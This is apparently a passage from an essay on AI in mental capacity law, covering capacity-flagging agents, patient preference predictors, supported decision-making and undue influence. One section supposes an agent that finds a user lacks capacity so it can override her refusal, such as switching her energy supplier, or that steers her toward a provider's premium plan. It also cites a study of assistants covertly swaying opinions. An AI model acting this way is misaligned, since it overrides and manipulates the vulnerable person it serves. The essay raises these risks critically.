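AI could help an assessor without writing the conclusion. The expert in BW's case never asked her about losing her home. A program that compared the interview with a list of the relevant information could have flagged the omission while he still had time to go back and ask her. He would still have had to judge her answer himself.

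### What happens when an agent checks every decision

An expert assesses a person once or twice, but an agent could assess them all day. Suppose an agent checks 200 of Mrs Pryce's decisions, and she lacks capacity for 10% of them. Suppose also that its *sensitivity* is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the decisions she makes without capacity, and its *specificity* is 90%, meaning it passes 90% of those she makes with capacity. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured how well an agent does this task.

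If a woman makes 40 small decisions a day, she makes 200 in five days. In this example, she makes 20 of them without capacity, and the AI agent flags 18 of those and misses two. It also wrongly flags 18 of the 180 decisions she makes with capacity. The agent is right about 90% of her decisions, but half of its flags are false, and it wrongly questions her 18 times in the five days.

The result depends on how often she lacks capacity as well as on how accurate the test is. The last row below uses figures from Tomoda, Yasumiya and colleagues, who compared a structured interview with an overall judgment of competence for 48 in-patients in Japan. The interview had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 67%.

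| Assumptions for 200 decisions | Correct flags | False flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% without capacity; 90% sensitivity and specificity | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 1% without capacity; 90% sensitivity and specificity | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 29% without capacity; 90% sensitivity and specificity | 52 | 14 | 6 |
| 10% without capacity; 83% sensitivity, 67% specificity | 17 | 59 | 3 |

If Mrs Pryce were nearly always capable, as in the second row, about ten out of eleven flags would be false. In the third row, which uses the typical rate of incapacity among psychiatric patients, almost four in five flags are correct. The legal presumption of capacity makes statistical sense because a flag is much more likely to be correct when the person's capacity is already in doubt. An agent should therefore look for a reason to doubt Mrs Pryce's capacity before testing it, such as her sending money to a stranger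 or contradicting what she said an hour ago.

A second test removes more false flags if its result is independent of the first. If the two results were fully independent, about 16 of the 18 correct flags would survive, but only about two of the false ones. Two results from the same model would not be independent, as the repeated answers in the Turkish study suggest. If the agent mistakes Mrs Pryce's short, misspelt messages for confusion when she has mislaid her glasses, it will probably do so again. A phone call from her daughter is a better second test because it provides different evidence.

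### When the assessor gains from the answer

Suppose the agent must follow Mrs Pryce's instructions while she has capacity, but may act on its own view of her interests when she doesn't. She tells it not to switch her energy supplier. If it finds that she lacks capacity for that decision, it can switch anyway, so its own assessment gives it more power over her.

Training an agent to complete tasks may bias it towards finding incapacity if that finding lets it complete more of them, even if the agent has no wish for power. An agent could also find capacity too readily if its provider earns commission on purchases, because the provider loses money whenever the agent decides that a user was too confused to buy something.

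People have the same conflict. Mrs Arnold's son judged her capacity to manage her investments and then took them over himself, as the Act allows. Mrs Pryce's solicitor avoided a similar conflict by seeing her without her daughter. No one can exclude an agent from the assessment in this way, because the same agent reads the messages, judges the person's capacity and carries out the action.

Defenders of AI assessment can reply that the agent's finding need not change who decides. If it only triggered an assessment by a person, a false alarm would waste some time but would not take any decision away from Mrs Pryce. This answers the most serious form of the objection and fits the barristers' view that AI should not complete the assessment, but it depends on what happens after the agent raises the alarm.

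If the agent holds a payment while it waits for a human, it overrules her until the human responds. If it sends her daughter 36 flags in five days, as in the first row of the table, her daughter will probably start agreeing with them without reading them. Even a careful reviewer may be influenced by seeing the agent's answer first. In a small part of the Turkish study, two specialists reviewed 60 cases, first without the models' advice and then with it. They revised their initial opinion in 13.3% of reviews without advice and 6.7% with it. Aydogan and colleagues treat this as a tentative sign of more consistent decisions. It could equally mean that the specialists had stopped questioning themselves or had learned from the first round.

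The agent could therefore send Mrs Pryce's daughter the proposed payment and Mrs Pryce's own words, and withhold its opinion until the daughter has formed her own. A flag should never allow the agent to do something it could not have done before. If Mrs Pryce refuses to change energy supplier, the agent should leave the contract alone whether or not it thinks she has capacity, and her daughter can decide whether anyone needs to look into it.

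## Can AI predict what a person would want, and how would a prediction count?

Suppose Mrs Pryce starts fainting because her heart beats too slowly, and the clinic recommends a pacemaker. She cannot follow the explanation, and she never made an advance decision that covers this. Her daughter's power of attorney covers only money, so the cardiologist must decide what is in Mrs Pryce's best interests, which includes considering the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. Her daughter thinks she would have refused, but isn't sure. The agent has fifteen years of Mrs Pryce's email and could, within seconds, estimate an 80% chance that she would refuse.

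A system that makes such estimates is called a *preference predictor*. Most research on them concerns medical treatment, so the pacemaker example is a fairer test than the choir example.

### How well do relatives guess?

To judge the 80% figure, the cardiologist needs to know how often a relative would be right. American researchers call anyone who decides for a patient a *surrogate*, and they usually test surrogates with hypothetical illnesses. In one scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking. The patient says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and the surrogate separately guesses her answer.

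In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler describe their 2006 review of 16 such studies. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, which gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time, compared with about half by chance. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand made no difference. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate, so the cardiologist has little reason to trust his own guess.

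More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life, so the figure doesn't show how well Mrs Pryce's daughter knows what her mother would want done with her savings. All the patients could still answer for themselves, because the researchers needed their answers to check the guesses. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are frightened and grieving.

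### Two ways to build a predictor

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that used no information about the patient except the prognosis. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the researchers had to leave out many of the harder scenarios. Knowing the patient seems to have given the surrogates no advantage over the rule.

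Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) explains, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then compare a new patient with the people in the survey. For Mrs Pryce, the result might be that 64% of retired teachers of her age with dementia would decline a pacemaker.

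Critics replied that Mrs Pryce's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what 64% of retired teachers would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tried to meet this objection. It proposed *fine-tuning* a language model, which means taking a model that has already learned general patterns from a vast amount of text and training it further on material from one person. For Mrs Pryce, this might include her emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. Her family could then ask the model whether she would want the pacemaker.

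Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype by early 2026, but another team, including two of their critics, Starke and Jox, had reported on something similar. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites that team's accuracy of up to 70.6%, which is about as accurate as relatives are.

### What the experiments measured

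Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They built a prototype, ACPAgent, on the language model GPT-4o and tried it with 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68. The participants said what mattered to them in daily life and in medical care, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. For each, they recorded whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), then saw the agent's recommendation and said whether they agreed with it. Their answers went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

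The participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. But in nine of those 65 cases the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, so it matched only 56 of the 75 original choices, about 75%. Recommending CPR to everyone in the first two scenarios and to nobody in the other three would have done nearly as well, matching 53. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but it is fairly obvious, because the researchers had given the first two scenarios a better outlook.

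Sim and colleagues see the nine reversals as a sign that the agent's reasoning made people reflect. That may help someone planning ahead, but the reversals are more worrying as evidence about prediction, because an agent that can talk people out of their own choices could presumably talk a tired daughter out of hers. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which describes a project to build a predictor for people including those ageing alone, cites the 86.7% simply as agreement between participants and the system.

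Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, asked whether a model can use a patient's values once somebody has written them down. They invented 50 patients who lacked capacity and needed an urgent decision, and described each one's values in five ways, using numerical rankings, questionnaires and short narratives. Three experts rated the model's recommendations, on average, 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. The model scored highest when given a short free-text narrative, which suggests that a page in Mrs Pryce's own words might be more useful than a long form. But because the patients were invented, nobody could check whether they would have agreed with the recommendations.

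The patients in Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* were also invented, and all 50 had cancer. GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of their choices between treatments. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

Real people's preferences may be harder to learn from a few examples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's earlier moral decisions about which patient should receive a transplant did little or nothing to improve their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to pick a patient, and 76% when they could also be undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it. Choosing between two strangers is also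 a different task from deciding about your own medical treatment.

Mrs Pryce's chance of a pacemaker could also depend partly on which company supplies the agent. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models, instructing them to take account of any preferences the patient had stated and to rate how aggressive their recommended treatment was. All four changed their advice only modestly when given the patient's values, and their advice tended to differ to begin with.

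Supporters of personal predictors often point to a larger study from Stanford and Google DeepMind, in which language models received long interviews with 1,052 people and then answered a social survey as each of them would. The models matched people's answers about 85% as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues report this as a match of about 85% and say that such accuracy would be much better than that of most surrogates. But if people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have matched 68%, the same as the surrogates.

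The only people in these experiments who had lost capacity were patients whom Nolan and colleagues had invented. Earp and colleagues explain that this is hard to fix because nobody can ask a person who has lost capacity what she would have chosen with it. She may die without regaining it, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. They suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions from older records with what those people say shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. Until someone does this, the accuracy figures measure how well a system predicts the hypothetical choices of healthy or invented people.

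There is also some doubt about what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues say it should look for the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. They give the example of a patient whose terror of needles would have stopped her from consenting to medicine through a drip. This seems humane, but it undermines the usual test of comparing predictions with people's stated choices. A prediction that differs from the patient's stated choice may then be correct, and somebody has to decide which of her choices to discount.

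### Show the email or predict from it?

Suppose Mrs Pryce wrote to a friend in 2016, "Ted's got a pacemaker. I'd sooner go in my sleep than run on a battery." The agent's 80% estimate might depend heavily on that remark.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a person's records reveal her views on the decision, her family and doctors should read them directly. In Mrs Pryce's case, the cardiologist should read the email, because fine-tuning a model on it loses the date, the recipient and whether she was joking. If the records don't reveal her views, the model will still produce an answer, but it will rely on patterns in other people's writing. It may give that answer in Mrs Pryce's own style, which would make a guess about the general population sound like her.

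Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search the records for relevant statements, sort them into those for and against the treatment, and quote each one with its date, source and context. The patient's family and doctors would then interpret them.

RW's case, in which a care home's own planning note was mistaken for his words, supports her argument. A retriever would have found that note too, but if it had also shown that the care home wrote it, the doctors might have asked whether RW had really said it. A probability would not have shown where the information came from.

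Earp and colleagues' partial answer is that a predictor could give reasons. It could cite an email in which John told a friend that he would never want to live unable to communicate, and John's family could judge how much that mattered. But a language model can invent a quotation or give a reason that had nothing to do with its prediction. The family would have to look up the original email to be sure, and they would then be using the predictor as a search tool.

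Marchegiani's dilemma is too neat because she counts only evidence that directly expresses a person's beliefs or commitments, which leaves little room for many weak clues that point the same way. Mrs Pryce may never have mentioned pacemakers, but over fifteen years she may have put off two operations, stopped taking a tablet that made her sleepy and complained about every night she spent in hospital. None of these would settle the question, but a model might find a pattern that a person might miss if the clues were scattered among 40,000 messages. A retriever could also list all the clues, though it would have to use a broad definition of relevance.

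She also doubts that fine-tuning works well enough. The Stanford models had the interview transcripts in their prompts, and she expects a fine-tuned model to do worse. The kidney experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the small network trained on people's decisions did better than models that only had those decisions in their prompts. But that network was much simpler than a fine-tuned language model, so the question remains open.

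### Would a correct prediction respect her autonomy?

Even if the prediction is right and Mrs Pryce would have refused the pacemaker, some critics would object to relying on it. In BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), the ethicist Annoni asks what could justify these tools beyond relieving relatives' distress. He doubts that respect for people's autonomy could, because it involves more than giving them what they would have preferred. Similarly, if someone correctly guesses how Mrs Pryce would vote and fills in her ballot paper, she has not voted, even though her preferred candidate gets the vote.

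Starke and Jox made a related objection before they helped to build their own predictor. They argued that respecting a patient means understanding and applying her reasons, which takes the kind of knowledge that comes from sharing a life with her. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know what a grandfather in a coma would want, even if nobody knows why he would want it. They add that relatives would probably predict a patient's choices better than they do if they usually understood her reasons.

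The objection does show that a prediction is not Mrs Pryce's own decision. But neither is her daughter's guess, and nobody thinks the cardiologist should ignore her daughter for that reason.

Unlike the critics, Hubbard and Greenblum (2020) argue in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence* that a sufficiently accurate algorithm should outrank the family. This follows if the only reason to ask relatives is that they can predict the patient's choice. But the daughter can also tell the cardiologist how her mother copes with hospitals now, and she will be sitting with her mother after the operation. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported predictors but wanted to decide for themselves how to use them.

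### Accurate for whom?

Some of those surrogates worried that predictors would be biased against minorities, or that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. A predictor's overall accuracy can hide bias against a minority. Suppose 1,000 patients need the same life-saving treatment. In a majority of 900, 80% would refuse it, and in a religious minority of 100, only 30% would. A predictor that answers "refuse" for everyone is right about 720 people in the majority and 30 in the minority, so it is 75% accurate overall, but it is wrong about 20% of the majority and 70% of the minority.

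Including religion in the model would help, but only if enough members of the minority had answered the survey. A personal predictor might avoid the problem for someone who has written a lot about her beliefs. If she has written little, the predictor has to rely on the underlying language model, and Marchegiani points out that such models learn from text that does not represent all cultures equally.

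*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) considers do-not-resuscitate orders. In American data, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have such an order, which partly reflects historical mistrust of medicine and partly real differences in what people want. A model trained on past orders would reproduce the effects of that mistrust, while forcing it to recommend orders at equal rates across groups could override the real differences. Ahmad also objects to fairness measures that treat the two kinds of error alike. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse resuscitation, she may die before anyone notices, whereas her family can still correct the opposite error.

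Ahmad's conceptual paper contains no new measurements of accuracy. But Mrs Pryce's cardiologist could reasonably ask the developer how often the predictor is right about people of her age and background, and how often it wrongly predicts a refusal. If the developer knows only the average accuracy across all patients, the cardiologist should give the prediction less weight.

### What a prediction is worth under section 4

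Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) think much of this dispute can be avoided. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, they argue that AI could make best-interests decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if predictors rely too much on impersonal information to show what a particular patient would have chosen. Such decisions are common in intensive care, where a faster answer would be valuable.

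*Artificial Intelligence algorithms cannot recommend a best interests decision* (Wade, 2023) is a rehabilitation specialist's comment on an earlier proposal. The title states his conclusion, which is specifically about the Mental Capacity Act. On his reading, doctors should ask the people who know a patient how she would make the decision, rather than what she would decide. The answer depends on the likely outcome and on her wishes, values and whatever else she would consider. He thinks an algorithm could help by predicting the likely outcome more accurately.

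The two positions are partly compatible, because a predictor can improve the information behind a decision without recommending one. For example, the cardiologist would like to know how likely a pacemaker is to stop Mrs Pryce fainting. But Weissglass and colleagues' argument fits the Act less well than it fits places where best interests is a separate standard for patients whose wishes nobody knows. Under the Act, her wishes are part of her best interests, so the complaint about impersonal information still applies. Consistency also has a drawback, because two women with the same heart condition should sometimes get different treatment if they care about different things.

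Wade goes a little too far if he means that what she would have decided is irrelevant. In Mr Briggs's case, the judge gave great weight to what Mr Briggs would have decided, but the evidence came from people who had known him and could answer questions about him. A judge would have much less to examine in a bare figure of 80%.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that her doctors should do it. A predictor addresses only the factual question. Section 4 does not require doctors to do what the patient would have decided, so even a perfect prediction that Mrs Pryce would have refused would leave the cardiologist with a decision to make.

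The Act has no special rule for predictions, but its existing categories are clear enough. The 2016 email is a written statement that Mrs Pryce made while she had capacity, so it deserves particular attention if it is relevant. A sentence that a model writes in her style is not her statement. The predictor's 80% estimate is at most evidence of her likely wishes and values. The cardiologist could reasonably consider it as a relevant circumstance if the predictor has a good record with similar patients, or set it aside if nobody has tested it on people like her.

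How much the estimate adds depends on what else he knows. Suppose that, before consulting her daughter or the predictor, he thinks there is a 50% chance she would want the pacemaker, and that each of them is right 70% of the time. If both predict she would refuse, and their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. If they disagree, he is back at 50%. But their errors may not be independent. If her daughter remembers the joke about the battery and the predictor relies on the same email, he would be counting one remark twice, so their agreement adds very little.

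He also cannot use the prediction to skip the steps that involve other people. A predictor of the kind Earp and colleagues propose estimates what Mrs Pryce wanted when she last had capacity. It therefore leaves out her current attitudes, which they agree doctors should ask about. She has already pulled off two heart monitors because the wires bothered her. That isn't in her email, and it may matter a great deal to whether she could tolerate a wound in her chest. The duty to help her take part means someone should show her a pacemaker, let her hold it and see how she responds.

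Consultation is similar. Even if the agent has read every message her son sent her, the cardiologist still doesn't know what he thinks about the pacemaker. He might also explain that she wrote the email the week after a funeral, or that she later helped Ted choose a new bicycle and said the battery had done him good.

People may still treat the number as an answer. In Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, critics of Earp and colleagues worry that clinicians will feel bound by a prediction, because American courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests when they can. The Act contains no such ranking, so English doctors have less reason to feel bound, but a precise figure can still sway them. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and keep people responsible for the decision. They also think disagreement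 could be useful, since a son who rejects the prediction might have to ask whether he is thinking of his mother or of his inheritance. This works best if he gives his own view before he sees the number.

The case for using a predictor is strongest when there is nobody to consult about what the person would want. Even a mediocre estimate might then be the only evidence of what she cared about, but a mistake would also be least likely to be noticed. If the law requires an independent advocate for the decision, the advocate could check the records behind the estimate.

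A person who still has capacity could turn predictions into better evidence by checking them herself. Some respondents to the 2024 proposal suggested letting a predictor draft an advance directive for its owner to correct and approve. The approved document would contain her own statements, and a refusal of treatment in it could bind her doctors if it met the Act's requirements. Funer and Hempeler worry that enthusiasm for prediction will distract people from this kind of planning. Mrs Pryce could have done it on the day she set up the agent, and it would not have taken her long.

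## Should an AI agent help the person decide instead of deciding for them?

The cardiologist has to decide about the pacemaker only because Mrs Pryce could not follow his explanation. But under section 1(3) of the Act, nobody may treat her as unable to decide until "all practicable steps" to help her have failed, and one explanation in a busy clinic does not exhaust those steps. The aim is *supported decision-making*, which means helping a person make and express their own decision. An AI agent may be better suited to this than to acting as her proxy, because it can reword an explanation as often as she asks and needs no power of attorney to do so.

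### What counts as help

The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* gives the example of Mrs Thomas, who has Alzheimer's and lives in a care home. She must choose between a flower show, her pottery class and a film, and having to choose makes her anxious. A care assistant shows her a leaflet about the show, mentions that a friend is going, and tells her several times that they will be back for supper. The assistant also promises that Mrs Thomas won't lose her place at pottery by missing a class. Mrs Thomas can then choose for herself.

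The assistant needed no special training for this, but she had to notice what was worrying Mrs Thomas. Under NICE's guideline on capacity, staff should ask people how they want to be supported and who they would like to help them.

To help Mrs Pryce decide about the pacemaker, her agent could turn the clinic's leaflet into six short sentences and read them aloud beside a drawing of the device when she is most alert. It could remind her of the appointment that morning and get her daughter on the phone while she asks questions. It would also have a record of everything it tried. NICE's *Decision making and mental capacity*, a quality standard, calls for such a record whenever an assessor finds that someone lacks capacity.

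What is practicable depends partly on the tools available. If a speech therapist needs an afternoon to turn a leaflet into pictures, a busy ward can reasonably say it has no time, but this will be harder to argue if an agent can do the job in a minute. AI could therefore make it harder to establish that someone lacks capacity, because there would be more help to try first.

### How well does the help work?

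There is better evidence that simple methods help people decide than that AI does. In a study published in 2000, Josephine Wong, Isabel Clare and colleagues asked adults with a learning disability, dementia or schizophrenia to decide about a blood test. More of them could decide as the researchers simplified the task. In 2010 Joan Murphy and colleagues tested Talking Mats, a set of picture cards that people arrange to show what they think about each subject. The 18 pairs in the study, each made up of a person with dementia and a family carer, felt more involved in decisions when they used the cards than in ordinary conversation.

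*PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested a website with AI assistants that help people plan their future medical care. One assistant interviews users about their values, another answers questions using material that doctors have checked, and a third goes through the consequences of each option. Twelve people tried the website with and without the assistants. With the assistants, they learned more, explored their values further and felt more confident in their decisions, and 92% preferred that version.

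This is encouraging, but the sample was tiny and the website is for people planning ahead, before they lose capacity. Confidence is also a doubtful measure for Mrs Pryce, who was quite confident that she had £60,000. There seems to be very little research on whether a language model can help people with dementia or a learning disability make a real decision they could not make without it. A useful trial would compare the same people with and without the agent, and have someone else assess their capacity each time.

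### Capacity that depends on the agent

On the afternoon of the proposed £5,000 gift, Mrs Pryce kept going back to the £60,000 she no longer had, even with the true balance on a card in front of her. Suppose the agent had drawn eleven coins on a screen, each standing for £1,000, moved five of them to a picture of her daughter's kitchen, and asked her what she thought. Suppose she had then looked at the other six and said, "That wouldn't pay for another roof. Give her one," but without the drawing would have gone back to the £60,000 within minutes. It would not be obvious whether she had capacity to make the smaller gift.

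She has a good case under the Act, which calls for assessors to use simple language and visual aids. The Code also allows people to use notebooks and voice recorders to retain information. Section 1(3) would defeat its own purpose if accepting help counted against her. People with full capacity also rely on accountants and written lists.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare a person who helps someone think to a prosthetic limb, which does some of a limb's work without replacing the person who wears it.

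But an agent may greatly influence what Mrs Pryce decides, whereas a prosthetic leg has no influence on where its owner walks. The drawing helped her keep the balance in mind, and she then weighed it herself. If the agent had told her that £5,000 was too much because she might need another roof, it would have done the weighing for her, and her "yes" would have shown only that she agreed with it. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it automatically, which is the kind of trust that worries Mrs Pryce's daughter.

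A related worry has come up in the debate over assisted dying. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026) says that a bill before Parliament would import the duty in section 1(3), so professionals would have to help people gain capacity to decide to end their lives. It suggests that some parliamentarians might wonder at what point this help could become, even inadvertently, support for the decision to die.

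Another objection is that Mrs Pryce would depend on the agent. If she has capacity only while it is running, she could lose it through a broadband fault or a missed subscription payment. But a man whose sister is the only person who understands his speech depends on her in the same way, and nobody would say that his decisions belong to her. An agent that Mrs Pryce can ignore or switch off is also very different from the compulsory framework that concerned Cobb in *Calderdale v LS*.

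She probably has capacity if the agent supplies facts, memory and pictures and she supplies the reasons. For evidence of this, an assessor could check whether she can explain her choice in her own words to someone who doesn't know what the agent told her, and whether she ever rejects the agent's suggestions.

### When the explanation steers the choice

The way accurate facts are worded can sway a person's decision. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that people choosing a treatment for lung cancer were more likely to pick surgery when told how many patients survived it than when told how many died. Doctors were swayed too, so being influenced by the wording doesn't show a lack of capacity.

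An AI assistant can sway a person's opinion without the person noticing. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had moved towards it too.

The choice of topics can affect a person's decision as much as the wording. The third PreCare assistant covers benefits, side effects, quality of life, medical expenses and carers' responsibilities. Doctors and social workers approved the list, and most people would want to know these things. But a woman who is afraid of being a burden might refuse a pacemaker after spending five minutes discussing what her daughter would have to do.

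It can also be hard to tell whether questions reveal a person's wishes or change them. A social worker told Hsu and colleagues about a patient in Taiwan who said nothing during a consultation and chose to have every treatment. The patient's relatives were shocked and kept asking questions afterwards. They learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient changed the decision. The researchers take this as a reason to explore people's values thoroughly. The questions may well have revealed what the patient wanted, but a patient who had simply given in to the relatives could have made the same change.

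An agent has an advantage here because people could check its log to see how it put the question. It could also ask Mrs Pryce what matters to her before describing any options, and tell her both how many patients do well and how many don't. It still wouldn't be neutral, because someone has to choose what comes first.

### What the law does about undue influence

Even if a person had capacity, English courts can set aside a gift or contract they made under someone else's *undue influence*. The challenger may prove actual pressure, such as threats. Alternatively, under the rules the House of Lords restated in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the challenger may show that the person placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then show that the person acted freely.

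The influence need not be malicious. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), a retired teacher in poor health gave nearly £300,000, more than 90% of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who had been looking after him. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside and held that it would have done so even if her conduct had been beyond criticism.

An agent that Mrs Pryce consults ten times a day could influence her in a similar way. If it steered her towards its provider's £40-a-month premium plan, a court might treat the company as the party she had trusted, though trusting a product isn't quite the same as trusting the firm that makes it. If it steered her towards making a large gift to the daughter who had chosen its settings, that daughter might have to justify it. People often do this by showing that the giver had independent advice, which the agent could not supply.

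NICE warns staff that even a supporter the person has chosen may be exercising undue influence, and tells staff to consult a safeguarding lead if they are concerned. Mrs Pryce's agent should therefore not be the only one who talks to her about a large decision.

### The case for abolishing best interests

Some critics think the duty to support people does not go nearly far enough. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, recognises that disabled people have *legal capacity* on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee that monitors the convention said that states may not take this power away because someone has limited mental abilities. It said states must abolish substitute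 decision-making, including best-interests decisions, and provide support based on the person's "will and preferences".

If significant efforts fail to establish a person's will and preferences, the committee would have others follow the "best interpretation" of them. It would also let people refuse support, and protect them against undue influence while respecting their right to take risks and make mistakes.

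The committee's basic objection is that capacity tests treat people unequally. Mrs Pryce's son, who is hopeless with money, can give away his savings without anyone testing whether he can weigh the consequences. His mother has to pass a test because she has Alzheimer's, and if she fails, someone else's view of her interests can override her choice. Cheap AI support strengthens this argument because it makes it harder for governments to say that enough help would cost too much.

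But the committee's approach might also give preference predictors a larger role. Under section 4, a prediction that Mrs Pryce would refuse the pacemaker is at most one consideration. If the only question were how best to interpret her will and preferences, a developer could claim that the prediction was the answer.

### When nobody knows what the person wants

In *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (2015), Melvyn Freeman and other mental health specialists argued that the committee's approach could damage the rights it was meant to protect, including the rights to health and life. A person who refuses treatment during a psychotic episode may lose her home or die before she is well enough to reconsider.

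The problem is simpler when the patient is unconscious, because someone else has to choose the treatment. Critics say this remains true even if the choice is called an interpretation of the patient's will. The committee's defenders can answer that interpreting the patient's will changes the basis for the choice, because the doctor must look for the patient's own values and may not fall back on a general idea of what is good for people.

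A patient may be conscious and still not make clear what they want. The Irish Times' *Judge appoints independent decision makers instead of siblings* (2024) reports on a woman with dementia in Ireland, where the law already refers to will and preferences. An independent solicitor visited her several times to find out what she wanted. She said she would hate a nursing home, "but it might come to that". By the last visit she was too stressed to discuss it. Her siblings could not simply speak for her, because they stood to inherit, and one brother had lived rent-free in her house for about two years. The judge appointed independent representatives.

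Will and preferences can also conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler uses *will* for a person's deep and lasting commitments and *preferences* for what she wants at the moment. When they conflict, he would generally follow the will. Mrs Pryce has been careful with money all her life, so on this view her daughter could stop an evening payment of £900 to an unknown roofer without appealing to best interests. But a supporter who decides which of Mrs Pryce's wishes express her real will has considerable power over her, much as, under Dworkin's approach, Margo's earlier self had power over her later one.

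In a 2014 report, the Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, rejected the committee's claim that the convention requires states to abolish all substitute decision-making. But it found that the Mental Capacity Act did not comply with the convention, partly because the Act ties incapacity to an impairment of the mind or brain, and partly because section 4 gives too little protection to the person's will and preferences. In 2016 the project proposed that anyone acting against a person's known will and preferences should have to show that this was a necessary and proportionate way to protect the full range of that person's rights, freedoms and interests.

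This goes further than the Law Commission's "particular weight", because it puts the burden on whoever wants to overrule Mrs Pryce. It also seems more workable than abolition. Her daughter could still stop the £900 payment, but would find it hard to justify cancelling the choir to save £240.

### Ireland's three kinds of helper

Ireland has tried to build much of this into its law. Its *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, which came fully into force in 2023, replaces *wardship*, under which a court treated a person as lacking capacity for everything. In the Supreme Court judgment *Child and Family Agency v General Solicitor for Minors*, Hogan (2024) called the Act the most fundamental change in this area of law for almost 150 years. Instead of applying a best-interests test, helpers must give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences as far as practicable.

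The Act creates three roles, which give the helper increasing power.

| Role | Who decides | The helper's main duties | How the role begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making assistant | The person | Obtain and explain information; help the person reach and express a decision; try to see that it is carried out | The person signs an agreement |
| Co-decision-maker | Both, jointly | Discuss the options; go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm to anyone is reasonably foreseeable | The person signs an agreement, which must be registered |
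| Decision-making representative | The representative | Find out the person's will and preferences as far as possible, then decide as the person's agent | A court makes an order |

The first two roles offer an answer to the problem of Mrs Pryce's eleven coins. Irish law treats a decision she makes with an assistant's help as hers "for all purposes". If she could decide only jointly with someone else, she might need a co-decision-maker. O'Keeffe (2025), a geriatrician, writes in *Co-decision-making in the assisted decision-making (Capacity) Act 2015* that the capacity test for this middle role is complex, and suggests thinking of people who need a co-decision-maker as having "partial capacity".

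The change has made a difference to some people. PILA's *Irish Court Confirms Marriage Rights for Adults with Intellectual Disabilities* (2025) describes a couple together for over twenty years. While the man was a ward of court, the High Court had temporarily prevented him from marrying. His care home later asked for a declaration that he lacked capacity to marry, but Judge Shannon refused because the care home had not displaced the presumption of capacity.

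The third role is still substitute decision-making, so it falls short of what the UN committee wants. The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026) reports that Ireland told the committee in August 2026 that it would keep the convention reservation that allows such decisions where they are "necessary".

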